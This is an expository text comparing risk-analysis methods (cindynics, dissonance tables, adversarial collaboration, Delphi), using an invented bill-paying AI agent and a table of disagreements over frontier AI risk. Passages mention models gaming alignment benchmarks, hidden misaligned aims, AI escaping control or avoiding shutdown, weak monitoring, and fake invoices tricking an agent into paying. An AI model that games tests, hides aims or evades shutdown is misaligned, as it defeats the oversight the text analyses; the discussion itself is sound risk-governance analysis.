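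Another limit that IEC admits is that a study with many stakeholders can take significant time and resources. Interviewing three people from each of the six groups on three dates would mean 54 interviews. At four hours each for the conversation, notes and sorting, they would take 216 hours, or more than five weeks of full-time work. An NGT session with seven people takes a few hours. The table of dissonances adds to the work, because the number of pairs to compare grows faster than the number of stakeholders.

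### Ten deficits that recur

Specialists in cindynics have identified ten deficits that recur in major accidents. ISTE's preface lists four as cultural, two as organisational and four as managerial. The signs in the last column are invented.

| Type | Deficit | Possible sign at the company |
|---|---|---|
| Cultural | Belief in infallibility | "The bank would stop anything really serious." |
| Cultural | Oversimplification | A single accuracy score decides whether to launch. |
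| Cultural | Self-absorption | Nobody looks at what has gone wrong at rival firms. |
| Cultural | Poor communication | Support staff know about wrong payments, but the engineers don't. |
| Organisational | Priority for production | Testing gets shorter so that the launch date can stay the same. |
| Organisational | Diluted responsibility | Five people can raise the payment limit, and each assumes that another has checked. |
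| Managerial | No policy for learning from experience | Staff refund a wrong payment and close the case. |
| Managerial | No procedure for dealing with danger | Whether anyone looks for hazards depends on who is free. |
| Managerial | Insufficient knowledge | New checkers have never seen a fake invoice. |
| Managerial | No preparation for a crisis | Nobody knows how to stop every agent on a Sunday. |

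The list is probably the easiest part of cindynics for a busy company to use. An interviewer could turn its ten entries into questions in a few minutes. One such question, "Who could stop every agent on a Sunday?", is a good one even for people who don't accept the idea of a hyperspace of danger.

It is also easy to fit the list of deficits to an accident after the fact. In the GPT‑4o case, for example, the absence of sycophancy from OpenAI's testing list looks like poor communication, and the company's trust in its numbers over its testers' unease might be oversimplification. These labels may be fair, but they are broad enough to fit many successful launches too.

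### What the applications found

The working group behind ISTE's book met from 2013 to 2017 to make cindynics easier to use, and took the Bhopal disaster as its first case. It found belief in infallibility and a failure to learn from experience, among other deficits. Lannoy points out that the group's analysis doesn't mention models of how toxic gas spreads. This omission is surprising because the method has a column for models, and it suggests that an analyst looking for organisational problems can neglect the physics.

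The book also covers the Deepwater Horizon oil rig, which exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in April 2010. The main factors in that analysis were pressure to produce and a failure to understand what was physically happening. O'Reilly's *Collection of Information on the Deepwater Horizon Oil Rig Accident* lists some of the evidence. An application to the regulator in February 2009 described a spill from a blowout as unlikely. A year later, workers noticed a leak on the blowout preventer, the device meant to seal the well in an emergency, and in March 2010 fluids flowed into the well in a serious loss of control. These facts come from an investigation's final report, so the cindynic study, which also used the 2016 feature film as a source, seems mostly to have reorganised what investigators already knew.

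A third case is the gangway to the Queen Mary II, which collapsed in November 2003 while the liner was under construction. Forty-six people fell 18 metres and 16 died, according to O'Reilly's *Collection of Information on the Queen Mary II Gangway Accident*. Earlier researchers had applied cindynics to mad cow disease and asbestos, which Guarnieri cites as leading examples.

Lombardi and colleagues used the framework differently, drawing on official records of workplace accidents in Italy to study deaths from electric shock in construction. Guided by the five dimensions, they described each accident with 13 yes-or-no variables covering the hazard, the event, who was responsible and whether the site had complied with safety requirements. A standard clustering algorithm then grouped similar accidents. The mathematics in the study comes from this algorithm rather than from the framework. They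 didn't interview stakeholders or draw up a table of deficits, so their study doesn't show how well the full method works.

### Explaining accidents and predicting them

Studies that look only at disasters can't show that deficits predict them. Suppose ten of 1,000 factories have a disaster, and nine of those ten had put production ahead of safety. The strength of this evidence depends on how many of the other 990 factories had also put production first.

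| Share of the 990 safe factories with the deficit | Chance of disaster with the deficit | Chance of disaster without it |
|---|---|---|
| 90% (891 factories) | 9 in 900, or 1% | 1 in 100, or 1% |
| 50% (495 factories) | 9 in 504, or 1.8% | 1 in 496, or 0.2% |

Suppose a researcher studies only ten factory disasters and finds the same deficit in nine of them. If 90% of safe factories also have the deficit, it provides no warning. If only half of them have it, a factory with the deficit is about nine times as likely to have a disaster as one without it. The researcher can't tell which is true without studying safe factories too. Hindsight makes the problem worse, because an analyst who knows that a rig exploded will look harder for signs of production pressure.

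ISTE's group tried to use the method before an accident, on a case with known malfunctions that hadn't yet caused any harm. It couldn't finish the study in the time available. The members lacked the information to describe the situation properly, so they couldn't identify the deficits. They concluded that they would have needed to interview the people involved, a step IEC puts near the beginning. The attempt therefore doesn't show whether the method can help prevent accidents.

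Even so, the English edition, O'Reilly's *Cindynics, The Science of Danger*, concludes that the approach "now allows" analysis before an accident. Lannoy is more cautious, judging the method mature for explaining past accidents and very probably usable in advance, though harder to apply. In 2003, Guarnieri argued that cindynics needed to be able to predict accidents, not just describe them afterwards. More than a decade later, two of the ten members who answered the French group's questionnaire still wanted a real case from outside to examine its predictive power. None of the studies described here tests that power, and IEC notes that the approach is less mature than traditional techniques.

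A proper test would be fairly simple to design. Analysts could fill in tables for forty similar organisations, seal the tables, and compare them a few years later with each organisation's record of incidents. Disasters are too rare for this comparison, so the researchers would have to count smaller accidents and near misses, and hope that the same deficits also cause disasters.

### Would it work for AI?

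No published work seems to apply the Cindynic approach to AI. Koessler and Schuett considered it for AGI companies but left it out, and the working group's cases all involve older technologies.

Lannoy's doubts about using the approach in advance apply especially to new technology. Lannoy notes that an innovative product has no regulations and little usable data, and that its models may be untested or missing. Three of the five columns would then be full of gaps for every stakeholder, making it hard to tell a careless company from a careful one. AI developers do have some rules to compare themselves with, including the European code of practice, but they have few records of serious accidents.

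The goals and values columns don't depend on such records. Before a company has sold any products, an analyst can find out whether it has ranked speed against safety. Nobody appears to have used both the Cindynic approach and NGT on the same AI system, so it is unknown whether the answer would reveal dangers that a good NGT session misses.

AI companies may be a better place to test the method than chemical plants. They update their products often, and a minor failure can reach millions of users within days, so an analyst wouldn't have to wait years for incidents to compare with the table. The company with the agent could interview five people for an hour each before launch, seal the table, and compare it a year later with its record of wrong payments. One company's results wouldn't settle whether the method predicts accidents, but they would show whether it had identified anything missing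 from the company's own list.

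## A table of disagreements about AI risk, and what it leaves unexplored

The Cindynic table of deficits covers each stakeholder separately. In a second table, the analyst compares the stakeholders in pairs. The same stakeholders go along the top and down the side, and each cell lists that pair's dissonances, or disagreements, under the five criteria.

At the company with the bill-paying agent, the cell for the engineers and the product team would list the payment limit. The product team has raised it to $500, but the engineers still believe it is $50. Either figure sounds sensible by itself, so an analyst who heard only one would have little reason to worry.

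### How quickly the table grows

Each pair needs only one cell, since the engineers' disagreement with the product team is also the product team's disagreement with the engineers. With n stakeholders, each can pair up with n − 1 others. Multiplying n by n − 1 counts every pair twice, so the number of pairs is:

n(n − 1)/2

The analyst compares each pair of stakeholders on up to five criteria, so four stakeholders (6 pairs) need up to 30 comparisons and ten (45 pairs) need up to 225. The company's study included six groups, which form 15 pairs and need 75 comparisons on each date. At ten minutes a comparison, three rounds would take about 37 hours, on top of the five weeks of interviews.

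An analyst can save time by merging groups, but this can hide the dissonances that matter most. If the analyst combines the product team and the engineers into "the company", the table shrinks to 50 comparisons and no longer shows their disagreement about the payment limit.

### Four positions on frontier AI

An analyst could draw up the same kind of table for frontier AI. The example here compares Anthropic, the evaluator METR, the US presidential adviser David Sacks and the US public. It is only an illustration because it relies on surveys and public statements, whereas the method uses interviews. Companies and officials choose their public words with investors, voters and rivals in mind, and an interviewer could ask them what they meant.

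In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophe from misalignment as low. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. Anthropic supports the rating with eight claims. For example, it claims that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that its safeguards are likely to limit the harm from several kinds of misalignment. It also claims that its threat modelling is sufficient, meaning that it has thought of enough of the ways a misaligned model could do damage.

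In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, rejects the idea that AI carries a fixed chance of disaster and argues that the risk depends on how people build and govern it. The essay proposes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and government powers to block risky training. Amodei also suggests waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one, but opposes a general pause.

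METR is a research organisation that tests AI models and reviews developers' claims about them. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's view of the misalignment rating. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

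Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* in December 2026 that Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company gets the government to write rules that suit it. In a post on X in October 2025, Sacks had already accused Anthropic of spreading fear to win regulation and blamed it for state rules that hurt start-ups. The concern is plausible because a company of Anthropic's size can afford compulsory assessments more easily than a small rival can.

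The US public is mostly uneasy about the pace of AI. In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 64% said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans in late 2025 and found that 64% feared job losses from AI and 56% feared becoming mentally dependent on it. Nearly half put curing diseases such as cancer among their top three hopes for it. According to *Anthropic Survey*, LeoDex's news report on the same research, only 15% trusted AI companies to decide how to develop and use the technology, while 43% trusted independent experts.

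| | METR | David Sacks | US public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Models: would Anthropic's methods catch a dangerous model, or is the risk low mainly because its models can't yet do enough harm? | Goals: is the proposed law meant to reduce risk or to protect Anthropic? | Data: how capable will AI be by 2030? Values: who should decide how to develop it? |
| METR | | Unknown. An interviewer could ask whether outside evaluators should be able to delay a model. | Data: METR has seen evidence that the public cannot see. |
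| David Sacks | | | Values: how should the country weigh slower AI against rules that may favour large companies? |

The cell for Anthropic and METR would be easy to miss, because both rate the risk as low. But METR does so mainly because the models have limited abilities, and that reason gets weaker as models become more capable. Anthropic also relies on safeguards and on evidence that its models are not misaligned. If the next model is much stronger, Anthropic could still rate the risk as low on those grounds, and METR might no longer agree.

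The cell for METR and Sacks is unknown because neither was answering the other. They might agree completely or hardly at all.

The last column treats the US public as one stakeholder, although 8% of Americans want AI to go faster. Someone who thinks AI is developing too fast may also dislike Amodei's plan, so the poll doesn't show how many people would side with Sacks on it. The choice of topic, like the choice of stakeholders, determines much of what the table can show. Anthropic and METR were discussing misalignment, so their cell leaves out job losses, the public's most common fear.

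### How a position changes between dates

The analyst repeats the comparison at later dates because positions can change, as Anthropic's position on slowing down did in 2026. In February, the company adopted a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the safety rules it sets for itself. The new version dropped the commitment to slow or stop unilaterally if Anthropic couldn't give enough assurance about the risks.

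Seven months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that the industry "must slow the pace" at which it improves AI models. It explained that AI had been advancing very fast since roughly that summer, and that risk prevention needed time to keep up. By November, Amodei was proposing legislation.

The two positions can be consistent, although they look like a reversal. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reproduces a reply from Amodei to Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate who had criticised Anthropic. Amodei argues that the company can raise safety standards across the industry much more effectively if it is at the frontier. A company that believes this has reason to avoid stopping alone and to support a law that slows its rivals equally. Anthropic's rules and the evidence both changed between February and November, but its view of how to make AI safer may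 not have.

Sacks could draw a different conclusion from the same dates, because a leading company may benefit when every company has to slow down. An interviewer could ask Amodei, "Would you support this law if it left you permanently in third place?" His answer might not be reliable, but the public record doesn't contain one.

### Nobody has to answer the other side

Koessler and Schuett object that stakeholders in the Cindynic approach don't exchange their reasoning. That objection applies especially to this table, because an analyst can fill in every cell without any two stakeholders meeting. The finished table may show that Amodei wants a law and Sacks calls it regulatory capture, but neither has to answer the other's point.

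Sacks and Amodei could both be right, because Sacks's charge is about who benefits from the law and Amodei's argument is about what happens without it. A compulsory wait between models could give safety researchers time they need and also protect Anthropic from competitors. If they had to answer each other, they might find they disagree mostly about whether a law could slow the largest companies without burdening small ones. Lawmakers could work on that question, for example by exempting companies below a certain size.

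Calvin's exchange with Amodei shows what a table of disagreements can miss if it is filled in before one side has replied. Calvin listed nine things that Calvin thought didn't fit Anthropic's claim to put safety first. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei answered that four of them, including deals for computing power, were ordinary business that predated the call for a slowdown. Amodei defended two more, including the changes to the scaling policy, as necessary for flexibility, and accepted that Anthropic could have handled the other three better. The two still disagree, but people following the dispute can now see that it depends largely on whether a company needs that flexibility.

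A dissonance remains unexplored when stakeholders know about a disagreement but nobody investigates it. This is a serious failure of the method, because an organisation can feel that it has dealt with a dispute by writing it in the table. Managers may also start to attribute the dispute to personality ("security always says that") and stop listening for new information. If one side has noticed a real danger, the company has recorded the warning without acting on it.

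### Four causes behind one cell

An analyst needs to know why two parties disagree to choose a useful next step. The parties may have seen different evidence, have different models of how things work, want different things, or use the same word differently. All four reasons could apply in the cell for Anthropic and METR. The cases in this table are partly invented, as are all its numbers.

| Cause | How it might look in this cell | Next step |
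|---|---|---|
| Different uses of a word | By "low", Anthropic means 1 in 1,000 and METR means 1 in 50. | Both write down a probability, a period and the harm they have in mind. |
| Different evidence | Anthropic has read monitoring records that METR has never seen. | Anthropic lets METR read them. |
| Different models | Both have seen the same good test results. Anthropic infers that the model is safe, and METR suspects that the tests can't detect the problem. | They agree on an experiment and write down what each expects to happen. |
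| Different values | Both put the risk at 1 in 1,000, and only one thinks that is acceptable. | Someone with the authority to do so sets a limit and publishes the reasons. |

The wrong response to a disagreement can waste months. For example, Anthropic won't persuade METR with more test results if METR doubts that the tests work, and experiments can't settle a disagreement between them about how much risk is acceptable.

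It makes sense to check first what each side means by its words, because this step takes the least effort. In the invented case, Anthropic and METR would both sign a statement that the risk is low, although one thinks it is twenty times as high as the other does. People can also argue over a word when they would agree on the number. *An Integrated Approach to Nuclear Risk Governance in Decommissioning* (Njogu, Mabon and Neighbour, 2026) describes how hard it is for regulators, operators and local people to agree on what counts as a "safe" final state for an old nuclear site. If one group means that nobody will get ill and another means that children can play there, they could argue for years even though both accept the radiation measurements.

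Sharing evidence is harder. Jurkovic and colleagues based their October review solely on Anthropic's internal risk report. METR had more access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which measured how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can see little more of it than before.

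The British Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee asked Anthropic about these redactions in late November. White (2026), who heads Anthropic in the UK and Ireland, replied on December 4 that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but couldn't provide the unredacted version. White said the missing information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers, and accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". These may be good reasons to keep the details from rivals, but they are weaker reasons to keep them from a regulator who could read them under a duty of confidentiality.

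Access to the redacted evidence might not have settled everything. METR reports that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about how to interpret it. This is a difference of models, or at least a shortage of good ones. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, sees the same problem across the industry. Cotra points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and that a model may do well on an alignment benchmark because it learned in training to game the benchmark.

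When the parties have different models of the risk, they need a test whose result depends on who is right. Researchers could train an AI to have a hidden aim and give it to a team that doesn't know the aim. If the team finds it with Anthropic's usual methods, METR should become more confident in those methods, and if not, Anthropic should become less confident in them. Anthropic already cites its experience with deliberately adversarial training as one reason to think hidden misalignment unlikely. That evidence would be more persuasive if METR had chosen the hidden aims and both sides had recorded their predictions.

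Koessler and Schuett recommend causal mapping for combining viewpoints, and it could help design such an experiment. Anthropic and METR would each draw the chain of events from a flaw in training to a catastrophe, with an arrow from each cause to its effect. Their maps might differ at only one arrow, such as the one from "the model hides its aim" to "the monitor notices".

Differences of values need a decision, and people may disagree about who should make it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI's risks worse, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself, especially if a company that is winning the race leads the effort. More evidence about AI's risks wouldn't answer this objection. Karpf and Sacks both distrust Anthropic's motives, but Karpf sees unrestrained companies as the main problem, while Sacks fears rules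 that suit one company. A table that listed both as "opposed to Amodei" would hide that they disagree with each other at least as much as with him.

### Same theory, different expectations

Surveys can sometimes help to separate different evidence from different models. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, put mostly the same questions to US adults and Anthropic staff. A Korean summary of the survey, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), gives the sample sizes as 10,980 adults and 1,334 staff, and notes that the two groups had similar views of what AI can do now. They differed widely about what comes next:

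| Question | US adults or workers | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030? | 39% yes | 91% yes |
| Will AI be able to do at least 80% of your current work by 2030? | 5% yes | More than 50% yes |
| What share of your working time could AI cover by 2030? | 28% on average | 75% on average |
| Does AI cut a suitable task to a quarter of the time or less? | 26% of those who use AI at work | 59% |

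Among both staff and the public, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was very similar in the two groups. The researchers conclude that the groups don't seem to have different theories of the labour market, as they would if, for example, staff thought AI could do most people's work without causing unemployment. They attribute the difference to the groups' experience of what AI can do.

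When the researchers put people's answers into an economic model, the median forecast for US growth in 2030 was 5.4% for the public and 17.1% for staff. Beliefs about how much time AI saves accounted for the largest part of the gap. So as a next step for the cell, Anthropic could publish measurements of how much time AI saves people outside the company on ordinary jobs, and economists could check them.

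Experience isn't the only possible explanation. People who already expected rapid progress may have been more likely to apply for jobs at Anthropic, and staff also have a financial interest in the company's success. The survey also compares unemployment forecasts, and two people can make the same forecast for different reasons. It is still a good example of how to examine a dissonance, because the researchers compared the groups' reasoning as well as their answers.

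### An attempt to make both sides answer

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find out why. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, ran one on AI risk in 2023. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*.

The 22 participants were in two camps. The concerned camp were experts in AI or related risks, and the sceptical camp were mainly "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record of predicting world events. They read and discussed each other's arguments over several weeks. They also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change someone's mind. The researchers wanted cruxes that would have an answer by 2030, so that participants wouldn't have to wait until 2100 to learn who was right.

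At the start, the median concerned participant saw a 25% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or something comparably final. The median sceptic put it at 0.1%. At the end, the figures were 20% and 0.12%, still more than a 150-fold difference. The gap had narrowed by about five percentage points, nearly all because the concerned camp lowered its estimate, and many participants attributed their changes to something other than the discussions.

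One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The researchers expected the answer to such a question to narrow the remaining gap of 20 percentage points by only about 1 point.

An example with invented numbers shows why a good question may achieve so little. A concerned forecaster starts at 20% and a sceptic at 0.1%, a gap of 19.9 points. If the answer to the question is yes, the concerned forecaster will move to 25% and the sceptic to 0.55%. If it is no, they will move to 12.5% and 0.05%. A no would narrow the gap to about 12.5 points, but a yes would widen it to about 24.5, because the sceptic hardly moves. If the chance of a yes is 35%, the average gap afterwards is:

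0.35 × 24.45 + 0.65 × 12.45 ≈ 16.7

Learning the answer would therefore narrow the gap by about 3 points on average, although either answer would change the concerned forecaster's estimate by at least 5 points.

The project was more successful at finding the cause of the dispute. Reading the other side's arguments had little effect, so the participants weren't disagreeing simply because they hadn't heard those arguments. Both camps thought very powerful AI would probably arrive by 2100. They disagreed about what would happen after that, and about how much evidence someone should need before believing in an unprecedented catastrophe. Sceptics tended to expect slower change and a chance for society to adapt. In Sacher and colleagues' survey, by contrast, the groups disagreed about AI's future abilities but largely agreed about the consequences for jobs.

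Part of the disagreement also came from the wording of the question. When the researchers asked about a broader set of disasters over the next thousand years, including a large fall in population and very low well-being, the median sceptic gave a probability of 30% and the median concerned participant 40%. A dissonance table that recorded only the forecasts for 2100 would not have shown that the sceptics were far from thinking AI safe.

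The study was small, and the researchers picked participants who disagreed strongly, so it doesn't show how a typical pair of stakeholders would respond. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a later survey that the same institute ran in April and May, asked when AI will outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The participants in 2023 already agreed that powerful AI was likely to come, so these similar forecasts don't resolve their main dispute, which was about what would happen afterward.

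For a company, the most useful result may be that people can learn why they disagree even if they never reach agreement. The company with the bill-paying agent could ask the product manager and the security specialist to each write down what evidence would change their mind about raising the payment limit. If the specialist answers "a month of trials in which no planted fake invoice got through", the company can run those trials. If either answers "nothing", the dispute is probably about values, and somebody in charge will have to decide.

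### When agreement makes things worse

Removing a dissonance doesn't always lower the risk. The engineers could end their disagreement with the product team by accepting the $500 limit and leaving their fraud checks unchanged. The cell would then be empty, but a thief could still take $499 at a time.

Anthropic and METR moved closer during 2026 on the overall rating of the risk from automated research. In February, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the company hadn't adequately supported this. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that the risk from the models of mid-July had been low, but also found it plausible that those models had already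 crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anyone who tracked safety by counting dissonances would have seen an improvement, even though the models had become more capable.

Agreement is good evidence only if the parties could have disagreed. Reviewers, like people listing risks, therefore need to work independently. If Anthropic and METR each have a 30% chance of missing a dangerous flaw, both will miss it only 9% of the time when they work separately. If METR simply follows Anthropic's reasoning, the figure stays at 30%, even though METR's approval makes people more confident.

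Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, thinks METR and Anthropic are too close. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges adds that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can take away any power METR has over it. These are good reasons to give less weight to METR's agreement, but weaker reasons to ignore its criticism, since close ties would normally make criticism milder. Anthropic had the right to veto the October review, and METR still published a harsh verdict without redactions, though a veto could stop the public from seeing an even harsher one.

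Njogu and colleagues show why some disagreements about risk should be resolved and others kept. They argue that conflicting ideas about risk can slow decisions, leave it unclear who is responsible and cause people to overlook serious dangers. But they treat the knowledge of experts and of other stakeholders as complementary, without ranking one above the other. A nuclear operator that persuaded local people to adopt its view of a site would lose any knowledge that only they had.

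A company can therefore treat its dissonances according to what they are about. If two teams disagree about the payment limit or about who can switch off the agent, the company should settle it the same day, because people can't follow two rules at once. If they disagree about whether the agent can recognise a fake invoice, it should leave both views in the table until someone has tested them. If they disagree about speed and safety, a manager has to choose, but can keep the losing side's reasons on file and reread them after the first incident.

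Even a small table will contain more disagreements than anyone has time to explore. The company could begin with those where the answer would change a decision and the harm would be hard to reverse if the more worried party is right. Each of these needs a named person, a likely cause, a next step and a date. The product team and the engineers could settle the payment limit in one short meeting, once somebody is assigned to arrange it.

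## Delphi: anonymous rounds of expert judgement, and how its results compare

The members of a Delphi panel never meet, but they can respond to one another through the organiser, who sends each disagreement back to the people who disagree. A Cindynic analyst can record a disagreement without either side having to respond to it.

The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, designed Delphi in the 1950s to get better forecasts from experts than an ordinary meeting would produce. Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, list four defining features: panellists are anonymous, they answer more than once, the organiser controls what they learn about each other's answers, and the result is a statistical average.

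### From an open question to a final estimate

Suppose the company with the bill-paying agent wants outside advice before launch. It recruits a payments engineer, a fraud investigator, a security researcher, a consumer lawyer and an accountant, who live in five cities. Rowe and Wright recommend 5 to 20 people with different kinds of expertise, so this panel is small but acceptable.

In the first round, the organiser asks an open question, such as how a customer could end up worse off, and each panellist sends back a list. This serves the same purpose as silent writing in an NGT session, except that nobody has to read their ideas aloud. The organiser then merges the lists into one questionnaire, ideally with the original wordings attached.

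In the second round, the panellists estimate how likely each entry is, and the wording of the questions matters a great deal. Rowe and Wright cite a 1940 survey in which 96% of people said they believed in freedom of speech, but only 22% said so when the question mentioned letting radicals hold meetings. "Will the agent pay fake invoices?" is too vague because one expert may think of a single invoice and another of thousands. Rowe and Wright also advise asking for frequencies where possible, since people reason about them better than about probabilities. The organiser could ask, "Out of 100 companies that launch an agent like this, how many will find within a year that it has paid at least 100 fake invoices?"

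The organiser then sends everyone the median answer, the range of the middle half of the answers, and the reasons people gave. In the classic version, only panellists whose answers fall outside the middle half have to give reasons. Rowe and Wright prefer to collect reasons from everyone, because two people can give the same number for different reasons. The panellists then revise their estimates or keep them.

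The organiser repeats this until the answers stop changing, and Rowe and Wright think three rounds of estimates are generally enough. In one experiment they cite, quality rose until the fourth round, while in another, accuracy rose until the third and then fell. Answers can stop changing while panellists still disagree. If three panellists stay at 2% and two at 40%, each with a good reason, further rounds may only wear somebody down. Rowe and Wright consider it a mistake to continue in the hope of forcing a consensus.

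Software can shorten the wait between rounds. i2Insights' *Modifying the Delphi method with continuous real-time data analysis* (2026) describes Durvey, a tool that can show experts the group's answers, the spread and the anonymous comments as soon as they submit their own answers. This keeps their first estimates independent, but the first expert to reply presumably sees little feedback.

IEC 31010 rates Delphi as strongly applicable to identifying risks, while Koessler and Schuett recommend it for analysing them. The open round may explain this difference, because a panel that begins with an open question can both identify and analyse risks. According to Rowe and Wright, most studies begin with a finished questionnaire instead because it is simpler. Panels in those studies can only estimate risks that the organiser has already thought of.

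### Five estimates, two rounds and two explanations

Here are invented answers to the question about fake invoices, written as probabilities:

| Panellist | First estimate | Second estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer lawyer | 2% | 8% |
| Accountant | 5% | 10% |
| Payments engineer | 10% | 10% |
| Fraud investigator | 20% | 12% |
| Security researcher | 40% | 15% |
| **Median** | **10%** | **10%** |
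| **Middle half** | **5% to 20%** | **10% to 12%** |

With five estimates in order, the median is the third. By one common convention, the interquartile range, which is the spread of the middle half, is the difference between the second and fourth. It shrinks from 15 percentage points to 2, while the median stays at 10%.

The panellists may have learned from one another. Perhaps the engineer explained that the agent can't pay a new supplier until the customer confirms the account, which the security researcher hadn't known. The lawyer and the accountant may have raised their estimates after the fraud investigator pointed out that criminals sometimes take over the email of a supplier the customer already uses.

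Or the organiser may have sent out the median and the range without any reasons. The security researcher, who had tricked a similar agent into paying three out of ten fake invoices, may then have seen that everyone else's answers were lower, assumed they knew something, and moved to 15%. The table would be identical, but the company would have lost the result of that test, which was the best evidence anyone on the panel had.

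Green, Armstrong and Graefe (2007), in *Methods to Elicit Forecasts from Groups*, note that panellists can learn as they refine their forecasts, but that group pressure may also make them conform. Anonymity hides who conformed, but panellists can still notice when no one else shares their view.

In a 1996 experiment, Rowe and Wright tested what makes people change their minds. Some panellists read only the others' reasons, some saw only averages, and some answered again with no feedback. Those who read reasons were the least inclined to change their forecasts, but when they did, they tended to move closer to the truth, and their accuracy improved most. The others made larger changes that didn't tend to bring them closer. A shrinking range of forecasts is therefore a poor measure of whether a panel is working.

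The same experiment gave some support to a theory of why Delphi sometimes works. Panellists who were more accurate at the start changed their answers less, so the average moved towards theirs. This would fail if the panellist who knew the most, such as a security researcher, was also the most modest and so changed their answer more than the others.

An organiser can guard against this by keeping the first estimates and asking anyone whose estimate changes a lot to explain why. Learning about the confirmation step is a good reason to change, but if someone changed because everybody else was lower, the organiser has reason to go back to their first estimate. The organiser should also look at more than the median, which would have been 10% in the first round even if the security researcher had answered 99%.

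### Is Delphi more accurate?

Delphi did badly in one of the early comparisons. In 1973, Gustafson, Shukla, Delbecq and Walster asked people to judge from someone's height or weight how likely that person was to be male or female. The best groups wrote down estimates silently, discussed them and then wrote final estimates, which is the NGT procedure for estimation tasks. Rowe and Wright report that on six of eight questions the Delphi groups did worse than the average of people working independently, and on seven they did worse than their own first estimates. Delbecq had helped to invent NGT, so a replication by other researchers would be useful.

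Other researchers mostly got different results. Rowe and Wright collected the evidence in *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999):

| Delphi compared with | Delphi better | No clear difference | Delphi worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups that talk freely | 5 studies | 2 studies | 1 study |
| An average of people who don't interact | 12 studies | 2 studies | 2 studies |

These scores are less decisive than they look. Of the 12 studies in the second row, only five reported significant improvements, and two of those may have used the same data. In another five, Delphi was better on most questions or by an amount that could have been due to chance. The other two found an advantage only under certain conditions.

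One of the five favourable studies in the first row, Van de Ven and Delbecq's from 1974, counted ideas and didn't test whether anyone's estimate was right. Graefe and Armstrong (2010), in *Comparing face-to-face meetings, nominal groups, Delphi and prediction markets*, left out two studies that hadn't measured accuracy on numerical questions, which left three for Delphi, one against and still two ties. One of the ties is Fischer's 1981 study, *When oracles fail*, which compared averaging, face-to-face discussion, Delphi and the procedure that had done best in 1973.

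Graefe and Armstrong also ran their own experiment with 227 students at the University of Pennsylvania. They formed 44 groups, mostly of four to six members, and assigned 11 to each of four methods. The fourth method was a prediction market, in which people buy and sell contracts whose final value depends on the right answer, so the price shows what the group believes. Each group answered ten factual questions, such as what percentage of Americans were 65 or older in 2000, given that the figure in 1900 was 4.1%.

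| Method | Average error, in percentage points | Questions where it beat meetings | Questions where it did worse than meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 5.62 | 2 | 0 |
| NGT | 5.92 | 1 | 1 |
| Prediction market | 7.07 | 0 | 3 |
| Ordinary meeting | 7.21 | – | – |

The overall differences between the methods were too small to rule out chance. Only Delphi did significantly better than a simple average of the members' initial estimates. For this kind of question, a company might have done about as well by emailing everyone and averaging the replies as by holding an NGT session or setting up a market. Markets may do better in other settings. *Prediction Markets versus Alternative Methods* reports a field experiment in which they matched Delphi on long-term forecasts.

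The students liked NGT best, rating it first on seven of eight points. Delphi panellists reported the most disagreement but also the most confidence in the final answers, while people in ordinary meetings had the least confidence. Graefe and Armstrong suspect that the people in meetings knew some information had not been shared.

### Why the experiments disagree

Researchers have used the name "Delphi" for very different procedures. Rowe and Wright compare some of the experiments to racing a Pekinese against cats to find out whether dogs are faster. In 1975, Sackman's *Delphi Critique* had already argued that conventional Delphi studies fell short of professional standards for experiments and questionnaires. *Introduction to Paper and Commentaries on the Delphi Technique*, published with the 1999 review, notes that validation studies are few and often omit important conditions.

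Delphi can help only if panellists know things the others don't. In one of the tied studies, all the panellists had the same information. Graefe and Armstrong think this affected their own results too, since one student is unlikely to know much more than another about the American population in 2000. They expect structured methods to do better when each person knows a different part of the answer, as with the engineer and the fraud investigator.

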